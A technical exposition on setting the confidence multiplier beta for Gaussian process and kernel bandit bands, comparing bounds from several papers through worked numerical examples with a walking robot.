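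Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, trace the inequality for infinite-dimensional spaces to a thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, which they say research on kernel bandits had largely overlooked. The averaging argument works in infinite dimensions, although Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, wrote that it breaks down there and used a more complicated "double mixture" instead. Whitehouse and colleagues apply the simpler argument to the first $N$ basis functions of the RKHS and then let $N$ grow. The determinant stays finite as $N$ grows because $n$ trials involve only $n$ directions.

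### A single unknown number

The simplest case is a constant function. Take $k(x,x')=1$, so that $f^*$ is one unknown number, with $B=1$, $R=\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The determinant is then $1+n/\lambda^2$, and $\sigma_n = \lambda/\sqrt{n+\lambda^2}$. At $n=100$,

$$\beta_{100} = 1+\sqrt{2\ln 20+\ln 10{,}001} = 1+\sqrt{5.99+9.21} = 4.90 .$$

| $n$ | $\beta_n$ | $\sigma_n$ | Half-width $\beta_n\sigma_n$ | Usual $1.96\,\sigma_n$ |
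|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.0995 | 0.42 | 0.195 |
| 100 | 4.90 | 0.0100 | 0.049 | 0.0196 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 0.0010 | 0.0055 | 0.0020 |

The all-time band is 2.5 times as wide as the usual interval after 100 measurements and 2.8 times as wide after 10,000. Having 100 times as much data raises beta by 11%, so the band narrows by a factor of 9, compared with 10 for the usual interval.

The simple remedy for repeated looks, dividing $\delta$ among them, gave multipliers of 2.2 at the first look and 4.7 at the hundredth. With the averaging argument used here, the comparable noise part of $\beta_n$ is larger at the first measurement, at 3.3, but smaller by the hundredth, at 3.9.

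Earlier constants were far worse. As Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it, the fixed-function multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues is

$$\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_{t-1}\ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

at step $t$. After 100 measurements this comes to about 780, for a half-width of 7.8 around a number already known to lie between $-1$ and 1.

### Back to the robot

With $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and $R=\lambda=\sqrt{0.1}$, the robot's two trials give a log determinant of 4.78 and a $\beta_2$ of 5.3, much larger than the value of 2 used earlier for illustration. At the untried setting $x=1$, the band runs from $-2.6$ to 4.1.

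The norm bound alone confines $f^*(1)$ to between $-2$ and 2, so the two trials have added nothing there. At the measured setting $x=0$, the band runs from $-0.7$ to 2.5, and its lower limit improves on the norm bound. A program should therefore intersect the band with the range $\pm B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$, which is certain to contain $f^*(x)$ if the assumption about $B$ is true. Ten more trials at $x=1$ would reduce the half-width there from 3.4 to 0.57.

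### Richer functions and several outputs

A function that can vary in many ways has a larger log determinant than a constant. Suppose half the log determinant is 20, with $B=1$, $R=\lambda$ and $\delta=0.05$ as before. Then

$$\beta_n = 1+\sqrt{5.99+40} = 7.8 .$$

If $f^*$ has 12 outputs, each with its own Gaussian process and the same constants, each process gets a failure probability of $0.05/12$. The term 5.99 becomes $2\ln 240 = 10.96$, and $\beta_n$ rises to 8.1. In the one-number case, 12 outputs raise $\beta_n$ from 4.9 to 5.5. The number of outputs affects $\beta_n$ much less than the information gain does, because it appears only inside a logarithm.

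If the outputs have different kernels, norm bounds or noise levels, each needs its own beta. A single beta for all of them has to be the largest of the separate values.

### The Bayesian alternative

Srinivas and colleagues also give a multiplier for the case in which $f^*$ really is a draw from the Gaussian process, with Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda^2$. For a finite domain $D$ with $|D|$ inputs, the multiplier at step $t$ is

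$$\sqrt{2\ln\big(|D|\,t^2\pi^2/(6\delta)\big)} .$$

Given the data, $f^*(x)$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, so it lies more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. The result follows by choosing $c$ at each step $t$ so that this bound equals $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2|D|)$, because the failure probabilities then sum to at most $\delta$ over all inputs in $D$ and all steps.

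At step 100, with 1,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier is 6.3. A million inputs would raise it only to 7.3. For a continuous domain, Srinivas and colleagues add a smoothness condition on the draws and use a grid that becomes finer over time.

With $B=1$ and $R=\lambda$, the Bayesian multiplier of 6.3 is smaller than the fixed-function one once half the log determinant exceeds about 11. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ and four input settings, going from 100 trials to 10,000 multiplies the noise part of the fixed-function bound by up to about 2.8, but the Bayesian multiplier by only 1.2. However, the Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior being right.

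The notation is easy to misread. Srinivas and colleagues write $\beta_t$ for the square of the multiplier, so in this example their $\beta_t$ is 39.2 and the band is $\mu_{t-1}\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}$. Using 39.2 as the multiplier makes the band six times too wide. Taking the square root of the 4.9 in the one-number case is a worse mistake, because the guarantee doesn't hold for the resulting multiplier of 2.2.

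### The choices in order

The numbers below refer to the one-number case after 100 measurements, where the half-width is 0.049, unless another case is named.

1. Choose the kernel. It determines $\sigma_n$, the log determinant and the meaning of $B$, so the choice has to come before the data. Software for Gaussian processes often refits the length scale after every trial, and the bound does not cover this.

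2. Choose $B$. Doubling it from 1 to 2 widens the band from 0.049 to 0.059. It is easy to confuse $B$ with the largest absolute value of $f^*$. When $k(x,x)=1$, the norm is at least that large, and it can be much larger for a function that changes abruptly. The units also matter. Recording speeds in centimetres instead of decimetres multiplies both $B$ and $R$ by 10, if the kernel and $\lambda$ stay the same.

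3. Choose $R$. The noise part of the half-width is proportional to it. For Gaussian noise, $R$ is the standard deviation, but for other noise it can be larger. Suppose a sensor is exact in 99% of trials and otherwise off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 0.1, while the smallest valid $R$ is about 0.31.

4. Choose $\lambda$. Beta alone is misleading here, because $\lambda$ also changes $\sigma_n$. For $\lambda=0.01$, 0.1 and 1, beta is 45.5, 4.9 and 1.3, but the half-widths are 0.046, 0.049 and 0.13. The smallest beta goes with the widest band. Durand and colleagues single out $\lambda=R/B$, which is 0.1 here. They also prove a version in which $\lambda$ may change with past data, as long as it stays above a fixed minimum and the log determinant uses that minimum. For rough kernels, Whitehouse and colleagues make $\lambda$ grow with the planned number of trials.

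5. Choose $\delta$. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises beta only from 4.9 to 5.8, so there is little reason to accept a large failure probability. If there are several outputs, divide $\delta$ among them, but do not divide it again among inputs or times.

6. Choose the realised or the maximal log determinant. The realised value uses the inputs actually tried and is never larger. If the robot repeats one setting ten times, the realised log determinant is 4.6 and beta is 5.3. Ten settings so far apart that their values are almost uncorrelated would give 24.0 and 7.5. The maximal value is mainly useful in proofs that need a beta known in advance, such as proofs about regret, the reward lost while learning.

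Two mistakes come from copying formulas between papers. Chowdhury and Gopalan use

$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta))} ,$$

without dividing $R$ by $\lambda$, because their regulariser is close to 1. Combined with $\lambda=0.1$ in the one-number case, this formula gives 1.4 instead of 4.9. With Gaussian noise, the resulting band would miss the true value about 16% of the time at the hundredth measurement alone.

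The second mistake is to mix two definitions of the information gain, one with a factor of one half and one without. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave out the half, so they write $\gamma_n$ under the root where Chowdhury and Gopalan write $2\gamma_{t-1}$. If a $\gamma_n$ of 20 that includes the half is put into Hu and Simchi-Levi's formula, beta comes out as 6.1 instead of the correct 7.8.

Even when applied correctly, the formula can give wider bands than necessary. Flynn and Reeb compute narrower bands under the same assumptions, but Hu and Simchi-Levi construct a kernel for which the width must grow with $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$.

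### Bounded noise with known variance, and heavier tails

The sub-Gaussian bound depends on $R$ even when the noise is usually much smaller than $R$ suggests, and it excludes noise with heavier tails. An important example is sub-exponential noise, whose tails decay like $e^{-c|\varepsilon|}$ instead of $e^{-c\varepsilon^2}$. For such noise, the expected value of $\exp(\eta\,\varepsilon)$ can be infinite when $\eta$ is large. The proof above therefore fails, because it averages over Gaussian random functions $g$ whose values $g(x_i)$ can be arbitrarily large.

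Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, replace the average with a supermartingale built from the length of the self-normalised sum, using the hyperbolic cosine. Their condition for sub-exponential noise has two numbers, a standard deviation $s$ and a scale $b$, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon_i|^m \le \tfrac12\,m!\,b^{m-2}s^2 \quad \text{for every whole number } m\ge 2 ,$$

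given the past. Their theorem then leads to the multiplier

$$B+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(b\ln(2/\delta)+C_n\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\Big) .$$

Here $C_n^2$ is an upper bound, fixed before the first trial, on $s^2$ times the sum of $\sigma_i^2(x_i)/\lambda^2$ over the $n$ trials, where $\sigma_i(x_i)$ is the uncertainty at $x_i$ just after trial $i$. This sum is at most $4\gamma_n$ for any regulariser, where the definition of $\gamma_n$ includes the factor of $1/2$.

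The result holds at all times up to $n$, but the user has to fix $n$ in advance. With a fixed budget of trials, the user can apply it directly. Without one, the user can apply it at horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, splitting $\delta$ among them.

For bounded noise with known variance, Martinez-Taboada and colleagues have a sharper bound for a fixed horizon and another bound for unlimited time. The unlimited-time bound has an extra logarithmic factor and no closed form, so a program has to solve for the half-width numerically.

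Suppose the sensor that errs in 1% of trials takes 100 measurements in the one-number case, with $\lambda=0.1$. A user who knows only that errors never exceed 1 must set $R=1$, which gives a half-width of 0.40. If the user also knows that the standard deviation is 0.1, the sharper fixed-horizon bound gives 0.16. But the ordinary formula gives 0.13 with the smallest valid $R$, about 0.31, and that band holds for unlimited time.

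Martinez-Taboada and colleagues acknowledge that the sub-Gaussian bound is sharper when $R$ is close to the standard deviation. In the one-number case with 100 measurements, the $C_n$ term, which is the main term of their fixed-horizon bound, is smaller than the noise part of the sub-Gaussian bound once $R$ exceeds about 1.6 times the standard deviation. The $b$ term can cancel this gain. For sub-exponential noise that is not sub-Gaussian, no valid $R$ exists, so their bound covers a case that the sub-Gaussian bound cannot.

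The noise variance may also depend on the input. When each trial has a yes-or-no result, such as whether the robot falls, the variance depends on the probability of a fall. Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025), in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, prove an all-time inequality for bounded noise of this kind. It weights each trial by its variance and does not include the dimension of the RKHS. An earlier inequality with the same weighting did include that dimension, which made it useless for most kernels.

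The drawback of the inequality of Metelli and colleagues is its large constants. At $\delta=0.05$, it multiplies the square root of its log determinant by at least 17, compared with a factor of 2.7 in the fixed-horizon bound for sub-exponential noise. The inequality establishes how fast the error can grow, but a band computed from it would be too wide for most practical purposes.

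## How much smaller beta can be made

The proof of the standard formula for beta bounds the errors from bias and noise separately and adds the bounds, as if the two errors always had the same sign. Flynn and Reeb remove the resulting slack without adding any assumptions. The part of beta that grows with the information gain is much harder to remove, and for at least one kernel it cannot be removed when the inputs are chosen adaptively.

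### Two conditions on the unknown function

Flynn and Reeb's argument amounts to a forecasting contest. Before each measurement $y_i$, a forecaster who has seen all earlier data names a guess $g_i$. The competing forecast is $f^*(x_i)$ itself, whose errors are just the noise. The forecaster can beat the true function only by luck, and Ville's inequality limits the luck. If the noise is $R$-sub-Gaussian, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times,

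$$\sum_{i=1}^n (f^*(x_i)-y_i)^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^n (g_i-y_i)^2 + 2R^2\ln(1/\delta) .$$

Flynn and Reeb then average over random guesses, drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel $(R^2/\lambda^2)\,k$. The left side is then at most

$$r_n^2 = y_n^\top (I+K_n/\lambda^2)^{-1}y_n + R^2\ln\det(I+K_n/\lambda^2) + 2R^2\ln(1/\delta) .$$

The values of $f^*$ at the inputs tried so far therefore lie in a ball of radius $r_n$ around the measurements. This condition does not involve $B$. It holds even if the kernel is wrong, because the kernel only generates guesses.

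The other condition is the usual norm bound, $\lVert f^*\rVert_k \le B$. The confidence set consists of all functions that satisfy both conditions, so it excludes functions with abrupt jumps, which a band alone allows.

For the walking robot after its two trials, with $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and $R^2=\lambda^2=0.1$ as before, $r_2^2$ is 1.19. The largest value the norm bound allows at $x=1$ is 2, and the function that reaches it equals 1.21 at both tried settings. Its squared distance from the measurements 1.0 and 0.6 is 0.42, which is below $r_2^2$, so the upper limit at $x=1$ is 2. The mirror image of this function has a squared distance of 8.2, which is above $r_2^2$, so it is excluded and the lower limit is $-1.15$.

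### Computing the limits

The upper limit at $x$ is the largest $f(x)$ among all functions in the set. The function that attains it is a weighted sum of $n+1$ kernel functions, centred at the tried inputs and at $x$, because any other component would add to the norm without changing the function's values at those points. Finding the weights means solving a second-order cone program, which maximises a linear expression subject to limits on the lengths of two vectors. Standard solvers can do this, but the computation grows roughly like $n^3$, and each $x$ requires solving a separate program.

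The dual version is much cheaper. It merges the two conditions into one, using a weight $\alpha>0$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \alpha\lVert f\rVert_k^2 \le r_n^2+\alpha B^2 .$$

Write $\mu_\alpha$ and $\sigma_\alpha$ for the Gaussian process mean and standard deviation with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda^2$. Completing the square in the merged condition gives the upper limit

$$\mu_\alpha(x) + \frac{\sigma_\alpha(x)}{\sqrt\alpha}\sqrt{r_n^2+\alpha B^2-\alpha\,y_n^\top(K_n+\alpha I)^{-1}y_n} .$$

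A program evaluates this for several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the smallest result. Trying many values doesn't increase the failure probability, because all the limits follow from the same two conditions. The program can choose $\alpha$ after seeing the data, and separately for each input, whereas $\lambda$ has to be fixed before the first trial. Minimising over all $\alpha$ gives the same limit as the cone program, except in degenerate cases. A coarse grid gives a slightly wider limit that is still valid.

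Setting $\alpha=\lambda^2$ makes the terms with $y_n$ cancel and leaves a closed form, with a single multiplier for all inputs:

$$\beta_n = \sqrt{B^2+\frac{R^2}{\lambda^2}\Big(2\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\det(I+K_n/\lambda^2)\Big)} .$$

The standard formula for beta adds $B$ outside the square root. Moving it inside, with the same regulariser, shrinks beta by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$, which happens when $B$ equals the noise part. In the one-number example with 100 measurements, beta falls from 4.9 to 4.0.

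| Method | Robot's band at $x=1$ | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $-2.57$ to 4.14 | One Gaussian process fit |
| Closed form | $-1.66$ to 3.23 | One fit |
| Dual, five values of $\alpha$ | $-1.17$ to 2.18 | Five fits |
| Cone program | $-1.15$ to 2.00 | Two programs for every input |

After clipping to $\pm2$, the standard formula still leaves the whole range, while the dual is within 0.02 of the exact answer.

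### A test over 1,000 rounds

Flynn and Reeb tested the bounds in a program that always picks the candidate with the highest upper limit. Each reward function was a random sum of 20 kernel functions on the three-dimensional unit cube, scaled to norm exactly 10. In every round the program chose among 100 random candidates. The noise was Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and $\delta$ was 0.01. The table shows the regret after 1,000 rounds, averaged over ten repetitions, for four combinations of kernel and length scale $\ell$.

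| Bound | Squared exponential, $\ell=0.5$ | Squared exponential, $\ell=0.2$ | Matérn 5/2, $\ell=0.5$ | Matérn 3/2, $\ell=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual, five values of $\alpha$ | 32.2 | 491.4 | 129.5 | 814.1 |
| Closed form | 88.8 | 1,206.2 | 197.0 | 1,741.2 |
| Standard formula | 136.9 | 1,518.4 | 331.7 | 2,421.3 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound | 314.1 | 1,433.0 | 553.3 | 1,707.5 |
| Random choice | 4,282.4 | 3,872.4 | 4,264.7 | 3,442.0 |

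The dual had the lowest regret on all six kernels tested, between a quarter and two fifths of the regret of the standard formula. Most of that gain comes from optimising $\alpha$, which the closed form doesn't do. The cone program did slightly better than the dual over the 200 rounds it was run, but by round 200 it took more than 15 seconds per round, while every other method took less than 0.02 seconds.

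These conditions were favourable, because the functions belonged to the RKHS and the program was given the true norm and noise level. Doubling the stated noise level changed little, but doubling the stated $B$ from 10 to 20 could noticeably increase the regret. Flynn and Reeb measured regret, not coverage, so the evidence that the bands contain $f^*$ comes from the proof. In four dimensions with $\ell=0.2$, no bound did much better than random choice.

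### Matching the regulariser to the kernel

Whitehouse and colleagues keep the standard formula and change $\lambda$. Leaving out constants, the typical half-width at the inputs tried is

$$B\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n/n} + R\,\gamma_n/\sqrt n .$$

Raising $\lambda$ increases the bias but lowers the information gain $\gamma_n$, because a heavily regularised model has fewer directions in which to fit the noise. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$ and $d$ input settings, the best compromise is to let $\lambda^2$ grow like $n^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$, where $n$ is the planned number of trials. The information gain then grows at about the same rate as $\lambda^2$, so beta stays roughly constant. A larger $\lambda$ also increases $\sigma_n$, so the band narrows more slowly than the constant beta might suggest.

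The gain is greatest for rough functions of many settings. With $\nu=5/2$ and six settings, a fixed $\lambda$ does not guarantee that the band ever narrows. With the matched $\lambda$, the estimated half-width falls by about half between 100 and 10,000 trials, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Whitehouse and colleagues used this to prove that the regret of the usual upper-limit rule grows more slowly than $n$ for every Matérn kernel with $\nu>1/2$. Earlier proofs required $\nu>d/2$. Whitehouse and colleagues call their result nearly optimal, which seems generous for six settings ($d=6$), where their bound grows like $n^{0.85}$ and the best possible rate is about $n^{0.77}$.

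The method suits long runs with rough kernels and a known budget of trials. It helps little with the squared exponential kernel, whose information gain already grows slowly. It also works with the bounds of Flynn and Reeb, who multiplied $\lambda^2$ by about 6.6 for the Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ and by 10 for $\nu=3/2$ in their 1,000-round tests, and used the same values for the standard formula.

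### Likelihood-ratio sets

The forecasting contest also works when the noise isn't additive. Suppose each trial only records whether the robot fell, and $f^*$ determines the probability of a fall. A forecaster states a probability for each outcome before it happens, and the score is the probability given to what actually occurred. The forecaster's product of scores divided by the product under $f^*$ is a non-negative process with constant expected value, whatever the rule for choosing inputs. By Ville's inequality, the set of all $f$ for which

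$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ln q_i(y_i) - \sum_{i=1}^n \ln p_f(y_i\mid x_i) \le \ln(1/\delta)$$

contains $f^*$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $q_i$ is the forecast for trial $i$ and $p_f$ is the outcome probability under $f$.

*Uncertainty Quantification Using Martingales for Misspecified Gaussian Processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2021) uses a Gaussian process as the forecaster. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) uses a sequence of estimates fitted to past data. A bad forecaster makes the set larger but never invalid. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian process forecaster, the condition above is exactly Flynn and Reeb's condition on the fit to the data, so their confidence set is a likelihood-ratio set with a norm bound added.

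Likelihood-ratio sets are the natural choice for falls, counts and other outcomes with a known distribution, because sub-Gaussian bounds don't use all of that information. If the distribution is only a guess, they are unsuitable. For ordinary measurement noise with only a bound $R$, the dual serves the same purpose under weaker assumptions. The theory of exploration is also less developed for likelihood-ratio sets. According to Flynn and Reeb, the 2021 paper has no regret bound, and the 2023 paper has a weaker one than theirs.

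### Must beta grow with the information gain?

None of these methods removes the log determinant. For inputs fixed in advance it isn't needed at all. The prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of the measurements, so the noise contributes $\sum_i w_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i$, and the squared weights sum to at most $\sigma_n^2(x)/\lambda^2$. With fixed inputs the weights are constants, and the multiplier

$$B+\frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

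is enough for one input at one moment. With adaptive inputs the weights depend on the same noise that they multiply, and this argument fails.

Beta can be much smaller when the inputs are fixed and the band only has to hold at a single time. For example, with $B=1$, $R=\lambda$, $\delta=0.05$ and a band that must hold at 1,000 candidate inputs, dividing $\delta$ among the candidates gives a multiplier of 5.6, regardless of the information gain. The standard formula gives 7.8 when half the log determinant is 20, and 15.4 when it is 100.

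In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked whether this gap is real or comes from a weak proof. They expected that it comes mostly from the proof, and suggested that a term growing only logarithmically with $n$ could replace $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$. The question matters little for linear functions of a fixed number of settings, because $\gamma_n$ already grows only logarithmically for them.

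In *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, Lattimore (2023) proved the opposite for a continuous-time version of the problem and reported experiments suggesting that discrete time is no better. Flynn and Reeb overstate this result when they cite it as showing that no better confidence sequence could improve their regret bound. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that Lattimore's argument requires a domain that grows with $n$, and that the error it constructs isn't an error in the function's value at any input.

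### How a choice of inputs can exploit past noise

A small example shows why adaptive inputs are worse. Suppose the robot has 100 gaits and a tilt setting $a$ between $-1$ and 1, and the true gain is 0 everywhere. Each measurement is off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The program tries each gait twice, first with $a=0$ and then with $a$ equal to minus the first result. It then fits a separate level for each gait and one slope in $a$ shared by all gaits.

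If the first result is $+1$, the second trial has a tilt of $-1$ and an expected result of 0, so the gain appears to fall as the tilt falls. If the first result is $-1$, the second tilt is $+1$ and the expected result is again 0, so the gain appears to rise as the tilt rises. Both cases suggest a slope of 1, and the estimate is close to 1 although the true slope is 0. The usual formula for fixed inputs gives a standard error of 0.14, so the estimate is wrong by about seven standard errors. With 400 gaits it would be wrong by about fourteen, because each gait adds a level to fit and the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of levels.

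Hu and Simchi-Levi turn the same mechanism into a theorem in discrete time. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in $a$ and a periodic kernel in a second setting $b$, and the true function is $-Ba$. The design passes 20 times over a grid of values of $b$. At each trial it sets $a$ to minus a weighted sum of all the past noise, scaled so that $a$ rarely leaves its range. The regression attributes part of the noise to the slope, and the error at the fixed input $a=1$, $b=0$ reaches a constant times

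$$\Big(B+\frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{\gamma_n}\Big)\,\sigma_n$$

with probability at least 6/11, once $n$ is large enough. Any valid beta for this kernel therefore has to grow like $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$, and the standard formula already has the right growth rate.

This design computes the past noise by subtracting the true function from the measurements. A real program could not do this, but a guarantee for all adaptive rules has to cover this design. The theorem does not address whether ordinary exploration rules cause comparable inflation.

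The theorem establishes the growth rate but gives almost no information about practical widths. When the periodic part has smoothness $s=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the constants in the proof guarantee the effect only after about a trillion trials. The gait example suggests that the effect can appear much earlier, but Flynn and Reeb's constant-factor improvements don't conflict with the lower bound.

The question is still open for Matérn and squared exponential kernels without an added linear part. The proof needs the linear part because the design works by steering its coefficient. The Matérn case matters more in practice because its information gain grows much faster. The theorem also covers only intervals of the form "mean plus or minus a multiple of $\sigma_n$". It still applies when the multiple is computed from the data, but it might not apply to a differently shaped band, such as the one from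 Flynn and Reeb's cone program.

### Making the inputs independent of the noise

Several methods avoid the cost by arranging the experiment so that the bound for fixed inputs applies.

One way to use a smaller $\beta$ is to work in batches. The program chooses all the inputs in a batch before seeing any of the batch's results, for example by repeatedly taking the input with the largest $\sigma_n$, which does not depend on the results. It then computes a band from that batch's data alone, eliminates every candidate whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, and starts the next batch with a fresh model. Vakili and colleagues attribute a version of this method to Li and Scarlett (2021). An older algorithm, SupKernelUCB, also separates its data into stages and achieves the best known growth of regret, but Vakili and colleagues describe it as less practical.

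Working in batches requires few checks. In the example with 1,000 candidates, dividing $\delta$ among ten scheduled checks raises the multiplier only from 5.6 to 6.1. However, the program can't react within a batch, and it discards old data, so a lower beta helps little if the lost data doubles $\sigma_n$.

Data thinning splits each measurement in two so the program can remain adaptive. If the noise is Gaussian with known standard deviation $R$, the program draws an artificial error $\omega$ from the same distribution and forms $y+\omega$ and $y-\omega$, which have independent noise. The program uses the sums to choose inputs and the differences to compute the band, so the inputs are independent of the noise in the band. Hu and Simchi-Levi credit Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026) with a near-optimal regret bound based on thinning and elimination.

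Thinning raises the noise level by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the multiplier for 1,000 candidates at one moment is 7.5 instead of 5.6. Flynn and Reeb's closed form, which covers all inputs and all times, gives 6.9 when half the log determinant is 20, so thinning isn't worth it in that case. If half the log determinant is 100, the closed form gives 14.4, and thinning's multiplier is much smaller. Thinning depends on the noise being Gaussian, because for other noise the two halves are generally not independent.

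One can also divide the domain into small regions and fit a separate Gaussian process to each, so that each model has less to learn. Vakili and colleagues report that Janz, Burt and González (2020) used this approach to prove sublinear regret for Matérn kernels with $\nu>1$.

Batching and thinning are less useful for learning a robot's dynamics. The robot's next state is the output of one observation and part of the input of the next, so the inputs depend on earlier noise even if the controller is fixed for the whole episode. A dynamics model therefore generally needs a bound for adaptive inputs.

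### Choosing a bound

For most problems with measurement noise, the dual with about five values of $\alpha$ is the best default. It needs the same assumptions as the standard formula and takes about five times as much computation, and its bounds are never wider if $\lambda^2$ is one of the values of $\alpha$. The cone program is worth the extra computation only when there are at most a few hundred trials and few inputs to evaluate. If a planner or a proof needs one beta for all inputs, the closed form is the right choice, and it is never worse than the standard formula with the same $\lambda$.

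For long runs, it helps to compute the log determinant as the data come in. With a Matérn kernel and a number of trials known in advance, it also helps to match $\lambda$ to that number before starting. If half the log determinant is likely to reach the hundreds and the experimenter controls the inputs, batches are better, or thinning if the noise is known to be Gaussian.

A user who is unsure of $B$ is better off entering a larger value than returning to the older formula. In the one-number example, doubling $B$ widens the standard band by 20% and the closed-form band by only 9%. The increase is larger when $B$ dominates the noise part, as it can in short runs. But the tighter bands leave less room for error if $B$ is too small. At $x=1$, the robot's upper limit of 2.00 comes entirely from the assumption that $B=2$, so a true gain of 2.5 would lie outside the cone program's band but inside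 the unclipped standard one.

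## Setting beta when the kernel, norm bound or noise level is unknown

The formulas for beta take the kernel, the norm bound $B$ and the noise level $R$ as given, but in practice the user has to guess all three. $B$ is the hardest to guess. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that can be used to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic prior knowledge.

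Engineering knowledge gives lower limits on $B$. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale $\ell$, a function of norm $B$ never exceeds $B$ in absolute value or $B/\ell$ in slope. If the walking robot's gain might change by 3 decimetres per second per unit of the gait setting, and $\ell=1$, $B$ must be at least 3.

### Data give only a lower limit on B

If measurements are exact, the smoothest function through the $n$ measured points, meaning the one with the lowest norm, has squared norm $y_n^\top K_n^{-1}y_n$. Since $f^*$ passes through the same points, its norm cannot be lower. The robot's two trials gave gains of 1.0 at $x=0$ and 0.6 at $x=2$, so $B$ must be at least 1.10. Each further exact measurement $y$ at a setting $x$ adds $(y-\mu(x))^2/\sigma^2(x)$ to the square of this lower bound, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the noise-free prediction and uncertainty just before the measurement.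 A gain of 1.5 at $x=1$ would raise the bound to 1.55.

Measurements never give an upper limit on the norm of $f^*$. With a squared exponential or Matérn kernel, the RKHS always contains functions that are zero at every setting tried so far but not everywhere. Adding a multiple of one of them to $f^*$ gives a function that fits the data equally well, and a large enough multiple makes its norm as large as one likes.

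With noise, the lower limit follows from the confidence set of Flynn and Reeb, whose ball around the measurements has radius $r_n$. For every weight $\alpha>0$, their merged condition limits the squared distance from the measurements plus $\alpha\lVert f\rVert_k^2$ to at most $r_n^2+\alpha B^2$. The smallest value that this sum can take, over all functions in the RKHS, is $\alpha\,y_n^\top(K_n+\alpha I)^{-1}y_n$. If even this value exceeds $r_n^2+\alpha B^2$ for some $\alpha$, the set is empty. Solving for $B$ gives the limit

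$$\underline{B}_n^2=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big(y_n^\top(K_n+\alpha I)^{-1}y_n-\frac{r_n^2}{\alpha}\Big) ,$$

or zero if the expression is never positive. The test rejects $B$ when $B<\underline{B}_n$. If $B$ and $R$ are both large enough, the set contains $f^*$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the test wrongly rejects $B$ at some point with probability at most $\delta$.

The test needs a lot of data to be useful. With $\delta=0.05$ and $R^2=\lambda^2=0.1$, the robot's two trials give a limit of only 0.07. If the robot instead tries $x=0$ and $x=0.5$ fifty times each and the results average $+1$ and $-1$, the limit is 3.4, which rules out $B=2$. This is still below 4.1, the lowest norm of any function with exactly those two values.

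An empty set can also mean that $R$ is too small. If the user trusts $R$, the remedy is to raise $B$, which uses no extra failure probability because $r_n$ does not contain $B$. But the bands computed earlier with the smaller $B$ were unjustified, and any decision based on them may have been wrong.

### A dip between the trials

Passing the test is weak evidence that $B$ is large enough. Suppose the robot tries the settings 0, 1, 2 and 3 and measures a gain of exactly zero at each. These measurements give a lower limit of zero on $B$, so $B=2$ passes. With $B=2$ and exact measurements, the gain at $x=1.5$ must lie between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. If the robot actually stumbles there and its gain is $-3$, the norm of $f^*$ is at least 30, and repeating the same four trials would not reveal this.

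Testing more settings reduces the chance of missing such a dip but never eliminates it. If the robot stumbles in only 1% of the range of settings, 100 trials at random settings have a 37% chance of missing the dip. A program that concentrates its trials around the best setting so far is often worse than random sampling at finding the dip, because it rarely tries settings elsewhere.

### How a fitted kernel breaks the guarantee

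The usual way to choose a length scale is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to the measurements. For the robot's two trials, the likelihood keeps rising as $\ell$ grows, so the best fit is an infinite length scale, which makes the function a constant. Noise alone can easily explain the difference of 0.4 between the measured gains. But the evidence for a constant function is very weak, because the likelihood at the maximum is only 2.1 times that at $\ell=1$.

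The effect on the uncertainty is much larger. At $x=5$, far from both trials, $\sigma_2$ is almost 1 with $\ell=1$ and 0.22 with the fitted kernel. Even with the full formula for beta and $B=2$, the fitted band at $x=5$ runs only from $-0.33$ to 1.85. A function with gains of 1.0, 0.6 and $-1$ at the settings 0, 2 and 5 can have a norm as low as 1.5 under the original kernel, so it can satisfy the original assumption even though its gain at 5 lies outside this band.

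Fitting the kernel to the data violates two conditions of the theorem. First, the proof averages over random functions drawn from a kernel fixed before the first trial, but a fitted kernel depends on the noise. The user can repair this by listing the candidate kernels in advance and dividing $\delta$ among them. With 20 candidate length scales, this raises $\beta_2$ for the robot only from 5.3 to 6.1 if the program ends up using $\ell=1$. The second condition, the norm bound, is harder to repair because $B=2$ is a different assumption under each kernel. For example, every function that isn't constant has an infinite norm under the constant kernel.

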